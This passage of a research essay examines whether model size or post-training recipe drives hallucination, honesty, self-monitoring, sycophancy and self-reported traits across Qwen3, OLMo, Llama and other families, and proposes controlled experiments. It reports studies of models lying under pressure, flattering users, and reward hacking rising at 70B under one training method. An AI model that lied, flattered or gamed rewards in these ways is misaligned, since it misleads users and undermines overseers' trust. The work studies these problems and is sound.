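Judging by the odds multipliers, though, the 14B may be the unusual model. On LongFact++, the multiplier is 2.7 at 8B, 2.2 at 14B and 3.1 at 32B. On WildHallucinations, the multipliers for the same three sizes, calculated from the start rate and the relative rise, are about 6.8, 2.1 and 7.1. The 32B is close to the 8B on both. On FActScore, the 32B's 5.2 is well above the 8B's 3.1 but below the 4B's 5.9. Since the 4B and 8B are distilled, a model doesn't seem to need full reinforcement learning to deteriorate this quickly.

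With only one model above the recipe change, these scores can't settle whether the recipe matters.

### The reference model may also be the teacher

Chakrabarti's explanation for the trend relies on comparing each model with a stronger one, called the oracle. For each token that a model might write next,

δ = ln( model's probability / oracle's probability )

The average of δ over the model's own choices is the reverse KL divergence, and the average of δ² splits into two parts:

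average of δ² = (reverse KL)² + variance of δ

The earlier student gave refusing and complying 0.5 each, and the teacher, used here as the oracle, gave them 0.9 and 0.1. The two values of δ are −0.59 and +1.61. Their average is 0.51 and the average of their squares is 1.47. Of the 1.47, the squared KL accounts for 0.26 and the variance for the other 1.21, or 82%.

Chakrabarti calls the variance "risk". With Qwen3-32B as the oracle, risk's share of the total grew from 31% at 1.7B to 49% at 14B. The proposed reason is that pretraining pushes the average disagreement toward zero, while nothing reduces the variance as much. When a model happens to sample a token to which the oracle assigns a low probability, it has to continue from that token, and further errors follow.

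If the 32B was also the teacher of some of these smaller models, distillation directly reduced their KL divergence from it, probably more in the larger students. That divergence is one of the two quantities being compared, so distillation could partly explain why the share of variance grows with size, and the trend might not appear in a family trained without distillation. Chakrabarti repeated part of the analysis with DeepSeek-V3 as the oracle, but that part covers the tokens just after a hallucination, not the change with size.

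There is better evidence that the variance matters within a single model. Chakrabarti reduced the variance of δ during text generation while keeping its average the same, and the share of unsupported claims fell by 35% to 74% in six models from the three families. These are the best results from several settings. The method also requires running the larger model alongside the smaller one. None of the six models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the experiment also doesn't show what full reinforcement learning changed in the 32B model.

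### OLMo 3 used nearly the same recipe at 7B and 32B

OLMo is a useful check because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), publishes the training data and code as well as the models. Chakrabarti compared OLMo-3-7B-Instruct with OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. According to Ai2's release announcement, *Olmo 3* (2025), the 32B applies the 7B's recipe to a larger model, despite its different version number. The 3.1 release also included 21 more days of reinforcement learning, but for a separate reasoning model, Olmo 3.1 Think.

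Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, the technical report, describe the same stages for both sizes. Each Instruct model started from a checkpoint that had already learned to reason at length. It then went through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Some details did vary with size:

- During reinforcement learning, the 7B could write up to 8,000 tokens per answer and the 32B up to 16,000. Ettinger and colleagues tried both limits at both sizes. Test scores hardly changed, but the 7B with the longer limit and the 32B with the shorter one behaved undesirably in informal testing.
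- The reasoning checkpoints that the Instruct models started from had separate training sets for each size.
- Ettinger and colleagues tuned the amount of preference data and chose the final checkpoints partly by informal testing, so the two sizes may not have had the same amount.
- In the last part of pretraining, which extends how much text a model can handle, the 32B had 100 billion tokens and the 7B had 50 billion.

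These differences are much smaller than the one between Qwen3's 14B and 32B, but the same training stage can still affect two sizes differently. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, reinforcement learning lowered the 7B's score from 20.7 to 14.1 and the 32B's from 28.5 to 25.0, which widened the gap between them from 7.8 to 10.9 points.

| Model | Supported claims (%): LongFact++ | FActScore | WildHallucinations | Relative rise (%): LongFact++ | FActScore | WildHallucinations |
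|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 58.7 | 43.2 | 28.4 | 39.7 | 62.9 | 44.5 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 73.0 | 57.8 | 39.9 | 136.7 | 24.5 | 49.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.5 | 30.9 | 21.1 | 25.7 | 35.1 | 25.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.4 | 53.6 | 29.6 | 60.0 | 52.6 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.2 | 76.2 | 37.7 | 79.5 | 174.2 | 91.5 |

The larger OLMo model's share of supported claims is 11 to 15 points higher on all three benchmarks. This is fairly strong evidence that larger models write more accurate answers even when the training recipe barely changes. From 8B to 32B, Qwen3 gains 10.2 points on LongFact++, 17.6 on FActScore and 1.3 on WildHallucinations, which is less on average than OLMo gains. We would expect Qwen3's gains to be clearly larger than OLMo's if full reinforcement learning had made Qwen3-32B much more factual. The families also differ in pretraining, so this comparison is only suggestive.

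The OLMo results support the claim about deterioration much more weakly. The relative rise is far larger at 32B on LongFact++, about the same on WildHallucinations and smaller on FActScore. The FActScore result is very uncertain, with a margin of about 41 points, and Chakrabarti leaves results like it out of the headline range because they aren't statistically significant. That is reasonable for each result separately, but the headline range therefore omits one that goes against the trend.

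The OLMo and Qwen results are also not fully independent. For much of OLMo's preference training, Ettinger and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, the largest dense Qwen3 model, to write the better answer in each pair and Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest, to write the worse one.

### Llama 3's two smaller models came from its larger ones

The Llama models differ more in how they were made. Meta pruned the Llama 3.1 8B to produce the Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, then distilled them during pretraining, using the 8B and the 70B as teachers. Meta describes their post-training as similar to Llama 3.1's. The distilled models therefore differ from the others mainly in how they were trained before post-training, much as in Gemma 2.

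At that split, between 3B and 8B, the relative rise jumps on two of the three benchmarks, from 52.6% to 174.2% on FActScore and from 21.3% to 91.5% on WildHallucinations. Pruning, distillation and model size could all have contributed. The shrinking starting rate again exaggerates the trend. The odds on FActScore increase most at 1B, where they multiply by 6.6, compared with 2.2 at 3B and 3.4 at 8B.

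Llama-3.1-8B also has a higher share of supported claims in biographies than Qwen3-32B (76.2% against 65.1%), despite being a quarter of the size. The facts a developer includes in pretraining probably matter a lot here.

### Honesty needs a different test

These results don't measure honesty, because Chakrabarti checks claims against the web, not against what the model believes. The study gives some reason to think many of the hallucinations are confident mistakes rather than lies. After the first token of a hallucination, a Qwen3 model's uncertainty about its next token falls halfway back to normal in less than one token. Also, when one unsupported claim directly follows another, repeated samples disagree less about the second than about the first.

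MASK does test honesty, by comparing a model's statements under pressure with its beliefs. Ren and colleagues found that honesty fell as training compute rose, but their result combines models from five developers. MASK also came out before Qwen3, so the study couldn't compare honesty before and after Qwen's recipe change.

Some of that fall could come from how the score treats cases where a model has no stable belief. The honesty score is the share of all cases in which the model doesn't lie, including those where it has no stable belief to contradict. Ren and colleagues found that larger models pass the consistency checks more often. Suppose a small model has a stable belief in 50% of cases and a large one in 90%, and each lies in 40% of the cases where it has one. The small model lies in 20% of all cases and the large one in 36%, so their honesty scores are 80% and 64%. The large model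 appears less honest even though both contradict their stable beliefs at the same rate. A comparison across sizes should therefore also report the share of lies among cases with a stable belief.

Training can change honesty without any change in model size. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 were trained from the same base model, but V3 lied in 53.5% of cases and R1 in 42.9%. With 1,500 test cases, this 10.6-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. R1 had extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning, though the two models' post-training differed in other ways too.

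Ren and colleagues also tried to make two sizes of Llama-2 more honest. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the 7B's score by 12.2 points and the 13B's by 8.8. Training the models' internal activity toward the patterns seen under honest prompts raised the 7B's score by 6.6 points and the 13B's by 13.1. Because each method helped one size more than the other, applying the same intervention to both sizes can change a trend with size.

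### Self-monitoring in closed model families

A related question is whether a model can tell when it has made a mistake. Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, a study from April, tested this in 20 models, including several from closed families. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it, and whether to bet that it was correct. The main measure is

withdraw delta = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

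A model that withdraws 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones has a delta of 30 points. A model that keeps all its answers has a delta of 0, however accurate it is. Delta measures honesty more closely than a hallucination rate does, because honesty includes admitting ignorance. But a low delta doesn't necessarily indicate dishonesty, since the model may be unable to recognize its mistakes.

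The three closed families show three different patterns:

- At OpenAI, the delta rises from 14.5 points for GPT-5.4 nano to 20.3 for the full GPT-5.4.
- At Anthropic, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 has a delta of 31.6 and the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 only 9.9. Opus kept 88% of its wrong answers and Haiku 51%.
- Google's four Gemini models all kept between 91% and 97% of their wrong answers.

Cacioli calls these comparisons exploratory, since each family has only two to four models. The developers don't disclose the models' sizes or training methods, so outsiders can't check whether the small ones were distilled. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 also belong to different releases, so Anthropic's pattern could come from size, a difference in training, or both.

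*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026), a companion paper, reports how the delta changes with model size on a single task of 90 questions. The delta rises with size in GPT-5.4, falls in Qwen (from 30.1 points at 80B to 11.2 at 480B) and stays almost flat in Gemma (18.3 at 1B and 12B, 16.7 at 27B). The largest Qwen model is a specialized coding model, so the effect of size in that family can't be separated from the effect of specialization. A model that gets 80 of the 90 questions right has only ten wrong answers to withdraw, so one more or one fewer withdrawal among them would move the delta by ten points. Most of the differences within these families are ten points or less.

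Gemma's flat trend also doesn't hold across the wider set of tasks. In the first paper, the delta is −2.8 for the 1B model and 24.8 for the 12B. Google describes one recipe for every Gemma 3 size, so this is some evidence that self-monitoring improves with size, or with the number of pretraining tokens, which rises with size. The two papers give different overall values for some of the same models, including GPT-5.4 nano, so their figures shouldn't be combined.

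The clearest effect of training in the April study appears in two versions of the same 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Instruct version has a delta of 17.1 points, while the Think version, which reasons before answering, has a delta of 1.7. This 15-point difference between models of the same size is more than twice the gap between GPT-5.4 nano and the full GPT-5.4.

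## Experiments that separate size from training recipe

A base model and its post-trained version have the same number of parameters, so comparing such pairs at many sizes shows whether a size trend existed before post-training. Training several sizes with one recipe is a stronger test, because it removes differences in recipe. But researchers have to train each size with more than one recipe to measure how much the recipe matters.

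### Base models and their post-trained versions

In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) gave a psychological questionnaire to 206 open models from 11 organizations. They matched 67 base models with post-trained versions. One of their scales, A, measures how willingly a model claims "unsafe" inner states and traits, such as distress, loss of control or a desire for power. It has 24 statements, including "I tend to be lazy" and "Gaining power is one of my ambitions". Scores run from 0 (least willing) to 1 (most willing).

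Post-training raised the average A score by only 0.04, but it changed how the score relates to size. Among base models, size and A were almost unrelated (a correlation of +0.11). Among post-trained models the correlation was −0.42, so larger assistants tended to claim fewer of these states. The change in A per tenfold increase in size was 0.097 lower after post-training (interval 0.044 to 0.170). Plisiecki and colleagues call this interaction exploratory because they hadn't planned to test for it, and they want it replicated on new models.

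The base models' answers were noisier, which weakens correlations. But the scale's reliability was 0.62 for base models and 0.87 overall for post-trained ones, and a drop of that size would shrink a correlation of −0.42 only to about −0.35, so noise is unlikely to have hidden a similar trend in the base models. Newer models also tend to be larger, so the researchers checked size ladders, sets of models from one family and generation that differ in size. A fell with size in 11 of 14 post-trained ladders.

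This is good evidence that the trend arises in post-training, but it doesn't show why. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that developers may train their most capable models more strictly. The same training recipe could also have a stronger effect on larger models. Their scores for individual models give some hints about the cause.

| Model | A, base | A, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.43 | 0.65 |
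| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Qwen distilled all six of these Qwen3 models, so the difference between distillation and full reinforcement learning can't explain their trend. A line through their post-trained scores falls by 0.13 for every tenfold increase in size, while a line through their base scores is almost flat. The trend comes mostly from the two smallest models, whose scores rose by about 0.2 in post-training. The other four changed by 0.08 or less, so the trend doesn't look like the result of stricter training of the large models. It could come from a tendency of small assistants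 to agree with whatever they read, since a model that fully agreed with every statement would score 0.83. Across the whole sample, controlling for this tendency and for refusals left a slope of −0.056, still distinguishable from zero.

(Plisiecki and colleagues say that they held the method of administration constant within each ladder, but they ran the three smallest Qwen3 models themselves and the three largest through a hosted service. The main drop is between 1.7B and 4B, which they ran in the same way.)

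In Gemma 3, by contrast, post-trained scores generally rise with size, although Google describes one recipe for all four models. The two OLMo models had nearly the same recipe and started level, but the 32B ended 0.08 lower. One recipe acting more strongly on the larger model could explain this, but each model answered each statement only once, so a gap this small could be noise. In Nemotron 3, A falls from 0.38 for Nano to 0.07 for Super and is 0.15 for Ultra. The large drop occurs between Nano and Super, so Ultra's extra rounds of distillation can't explain it.

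The study measured self-reports rather than refusal, sycophancy or honesty. An assistant that denies being tense may be telling the truth, and one that claims to want power may just be agreeing with the questionnaire. The same design can be used to study those three behaviors, but the results may differ.

De Marez and colleagues used the same design for sycophancy, with partly similar results. Among instruction-tuned models, larger ones abandoned correct answers less often, with correlations of −0.70 or stronger at every level of confidence. Base models showed no significant trend in flip rates. But under pressure, a family's largest base model favored the true answer more strongly than its smallest in 81% of cases. This difference didn't show up in flip rates because it was often too small to change the outcome. Part of the size effect on sycophancy therefore seems to exist before post-training,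 which then makes it much easier to see.

Post-training could widen the gap between small and large models even if both had the same recipe. Yao and colleagues found that post-training multiplied a model's lead (its preference for its own answer) by a similar factor at every size they tested, up to 72B. Suppose a small base model has a lead of 1.0, a large one has a lead of 1.4, and post-training multiplies both by five. The gap grows from 0.4 to 2.0, and the larger model now keeps its answer when faced with claims that would change the smaller model's answer.

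In both studies, "post-trained" means whatever the developer did to that size. Any differences in recipe within a family remain in the comparison.

### Several sizes trained with one recipe

Researchers can remove those differences by training the models themselves. In *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained models to ask search questions that gather the evidence for an answer. This isn't a safety behavior, but they were unusually careful about comparing model sizes.

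One experiment used the same recipe to train Qwen3 models of three sizes to imitate good questions. The gains below show how much the share of required evidence found rose, in percentage points, compared with the same model prompted but not trained.

| Model size | Gain on MuSiQue | Gain on StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 11.0 | 3.1 |
| 4B | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| 8B | 4.9 | 8.0 |

The smallest model gained the most on one benchmark and the least on the other, so Levy and colleagues reasonably decline to report any ordering by size. From StrategyQA alone, they could have reported a clear scaling trend.

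Levy and colleagues then applied preference training at 8B and 32B and measured how much better each model became at picking the more useful of two questions. The gain was 4.3 points at 8B (interval 1.2 to 7.4) and 3.1 points at 32B (0.1 to 6.3). The gain was no larger at 32B, but they didn't test the two gains against each other, so a modest difference in either direction is possible. When they kept only pairs of questions with similar lengths, the gain was 5.9 points at 8B and 0.9 at 32B, so much of what the 32B model learned may have been a preference for questions of a certain length.

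Levy and colleagues warn against comparing the best checkpoint of each size, because this can make an effect of selection look like an effect of scale. For example, if each model's checkpoints vary randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, a researcher who picks the best of 3 checkpoints for a small model and the best of 10 for a large one will overstate their typical scores by about 2.5 and 4.6 points. The large model will look about 2 points better only because the researcher had more checkpoints to choose from.

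Real checkpoints can vary much more than this. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) tracks the helpfulness of a model's TruthfulQA answers during one supervised training run. Helpfulness fell from 94.9% at step 20 to 59.6% at step 40, then recovered to 87.4% by step 80. A researcher who chose the checkpoint after seeing such scores could get almost any trend. Levy and colleagues decided to report the final checkpoint first before they looked at the 32B model's preference results. The checkpoint with the lowest imitation loss would have given a gain of only 1.6 points.

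The starting models matter too. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies one reinforcement learning recipe to five assistants with 3 to 4 billion parameters, changing only the starting weights and the numerical precision. This is a good way to check that a method works on more than one model, but the five are finished assistants from different developers, so the effects of their earlier training recipes are still present. A comparison across model sizes has the same problem if it starts from released assistants. Starting from base models avoids most of it.

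Even a perfectly matched ladder shows the size trend under only one recipe. In the staged safety training of Qwen3 models described earlier, the trend was steep or almost flat depending on the method. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that its training methods reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs with models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, but in none of the runs at 70B, where reward hacking rose by an average of 23%. A developer who tested these methods only on the smaller models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about reward hacking at 70B. The training did little to reduce sycophancy at either scale.

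### Two sizes and two recipes

The most informative experiment would train two base models of different sizes, each once by distillation and once with full reinforcement learning (RL). A family like Qwen3 includes only two of these four combinations, a small distilled model and a large model trained with full RL.

The invented scores below show why the other two are needed. They are the percentage of users' wrong suggestions that each model resists.

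| What is true | 4B distilled | 4B full RL | 32B distilled | 32B full RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only size matters | 60 | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| Only the recipe matters | 60 | 75 | 60 | 75 |
| Full RL helps only the large model | 60 | 60 | 60 | 75 |
| Size helps and full RL hurts | 70 | 60 | 80 | 70 |

In the first three rows, the released models score 60 and 75, so an outsider can't tell these situations apart. In the last row both score 70, so the outsider would wrongly conclude that neither size nor recipe has any effect.

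With all four scores, the effects are easy to calculate. Write S and L for the small and large model, and D and R for distillation and full RL:

size effect = ½ · [ (LD − SD) + (LR − SR) ]

recipe effect = ½ · [ (SR − SD) + (LR − LD) ]

interaction = (LR − LD) − (SR − SD)

The only effect in the first row is 15 points for size, and the only effect in the second is 15 points for recipe. In the third row, size and recipe each have an average effect of 7.5 points, with an interaction of 15. These averages are misleading because size adds nothing under distillation and 15 points under full RL, so a report should always include the four separate scores. The fourth row has a size effect of 10 points, a recipe effect of −10 and no interaction.

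The bias formula used for Qwen3 assumes that the recipe has the same effect at every size, meaning that the interaction between recipe and size is zero. This experiment would test that assumption.

Researchers would need to run the full set of tests for refusal, sycophancy and honesty on all four models, because the effects of size and training recipe could easily differ between behaviors. For example, hallucination might depend mostly on size, and sycophancy mostly on the recipe. They would also need more than one measure of each behavior, such as both over-refusal and harmful compliance when testing refusal.

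### Controlled comparisons so far

Parts of this experiment have been done. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, trained base models of several sizes on the same questions, using either distillation or reinforcement learning. The models trained with reinforcement learning usually scored higher, but they were tested only on mathematics.

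In *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared distillation with ordinary supervised fine-tuning for Llama students of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They first trained a 70B teacher on a set of instructions and answers, then trained each student on the same set, with or without the teacher's probabilities. With 10,000 examples, distillation raised the average score across five tests of reasoning, science and instruction following by up to 5 points. With all 939,000 examples, the 8B student scored 51.5 with distillation and 51.6 without it. When they replaced the teacher with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had received far more training, distillation raised scores by about 4 points even with the full set.

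The size of a "distillation effect" thus depends on how much data the student has and on what the teacher learned elsewhere. A two-by-two experiment with a small dataset or an unusually good teacher could show a large recipe effect that wouldn't appear under other conditions. Liu, Ma and colleagues didn't include reinforcement learning or any safety tests in this comparison.

*ThinkSafe* (2026) trained similar-sized models from different families on each other's answers and scored their safety. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B became 25.3% safer after training on Qwen3-8B's answers, but reasoning got worse in every cross-family pairing. The choice of teacher can therefore change safety a lot, but the comparison includes no model trained by reinforcement learning on the same prompts.

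OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares two models that differ only in safety training. One learned to refuse harmful requests, and the other learned to give as helpful an answer as safety allows. OpenAI found broadly similar patterns when it compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in architecture, data and overall ability. The matched pair shows that developers can build such controls, but a second pair at another size would have shown whether the effect of the safety training depends on size.

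### What the two arms should share

The distilled model's teacher was trained on data that may be missing from the RL model's training. If the teacher trained on 100,000 examples of good refusals and the RL model on none, a gap between the distilled model and the RL model could come entirely from those examples rather than from distillation.

Researchers could give the RL model the same prompts, example answers and rewards that the teacher had. This would remove the difference in data, but the teacher would still be larger and have more knowledge. To separate the effect of distillation from that of the large teacher, researchers could add a third version of each model by distilling the finished RL model into a fresh copy of its own base, as Thinking Machines did for mathematics. If the copy behaves like the RL model, distillation itself changes little, and any difference between the copy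 and the large teacher's student must come from the large teacher.

The checkpoint from which the two arms start also matters. Both arms of Qwen's 8B comparison started from a distilled checkpoint. That works for testing which method improves mathematics faster, but it could hide most of a difference in sycophancy, because arms that share a supervised stage may also share most of their sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On all three of its benchmarks, the models' sycophancy scores after supervised fine-tuning were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training.

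Later training stages can still change behavior. OLMo 3 7B agreed with users' opinions 79.6% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 93.5% at the end of training. But the starting point probably matters more for the RL arm than for the distilled one. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning moved models' token preferences much less than supervised fine-tuning did. A model that handles refusals badly before RL may therefore still do so afterward. The cleanest design starts both arms from the base model and gives the RL arm supervised data that the teacher didn't write.

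### Cost and repeated runs

Training a 4B and a 32B model, each once with distillation and once with reinforcement learning, would take roughly 89,000 GPU hours. This estimate scales up Qwen's 8B comparison by assuming that GPU hours grow in proportion to model size. Reinforcement learning on the 32B model makes up about four fifths of the total. The estimate is low because Qwen's comparison covered only mathematics and coding.

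One set of four runs isn't enough, since two runs of the same recipe can produce different models. If scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the interaction has a standard error of 4 points with one run per model, because it combines all four scores. With three runs per model, the error falls to 2.3 points. The size and recipe effects are averages, so their errors are half as large. Three runs per model would be enough to detect the 15-point interaction in the example but not a 3-point one.

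Levy and colleagues found much less variation than this. The scores from four repeats of their final training stage had a standard deviation of less than one point. However, all four repeats started from the same supervised checkpoint, so the figure doesn't include variation from earlier stages. Safety scores may also vary more than the scores they measured.

Three full repeats would take about 270,000 GPU hours, nearly twice as many as NVIDIA used for reasoning RL on Llama-Nemotron Ultra. A university could instead run the experiment on 1.7B and 8B models in about 72,000 GPU hours, but it might miss an effect that appears only in larger models.

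The experiment would take far less compute for Alibaba, which already has a distilled 4B and a 32B with full RL. It would still need to train a 4B with full RL (about 9,000 GPU hours by the same estimate) and distill a 32B from the flagship (about 7,000). Together these would take fewer GPU hours than the RL run in its published 8B comparison. The existing 4B would also need to have been distilled from the flagship, or the two distilled models would differ in teacher as well as size.

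### What developers would need to disclose

Outsiders could learn a lot from released models if developers described the training of each size separately. The most useful single fact is which stages each size went through, and in what order. With it, anyone can calculate how far a given recipe effect would distort a trend. After that, for each size, a developer would need to state:

- the starting checkpoint, including any pruning or distillation during pretraining, and the number of pretraining tokens
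- the exact version of every teacher, and what safety training that teacher had
- who wrote the training answers, and what share of the prompts were harmful, harmless but alarming, based on false premises, or colored by a user's opinion
- any rewards for refusing, for abstaining and for avoiding needless refusals
- the number of reinforcement learning steps and preference pairs, and for distillation the direction of the KL divergence and the tokens it covered
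- the rule for choosing the released checkpoint, and how many candidates there were

Developers should also report safety scores for each model size. Google pools its Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 results across sizes, so even a reader who knows the whole training recipe can't tell how safety changes with size.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues could trace sycophancy through training only because the developers had released a checkpoint after each stage, along with most of the training data. They note that the final weights alone wouldn't have been enough to do this. Stage checkpoints for two sizes of one model family would let outsiders see at which stage a gap between the sizes appears.

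A developer may have commercial reasons to keep its prompts and teacher models private. It could still release a second version of one small model, trained with the flagship's recipe, so that outsiders could compare the two versions and measure the recipe's effect at that size.
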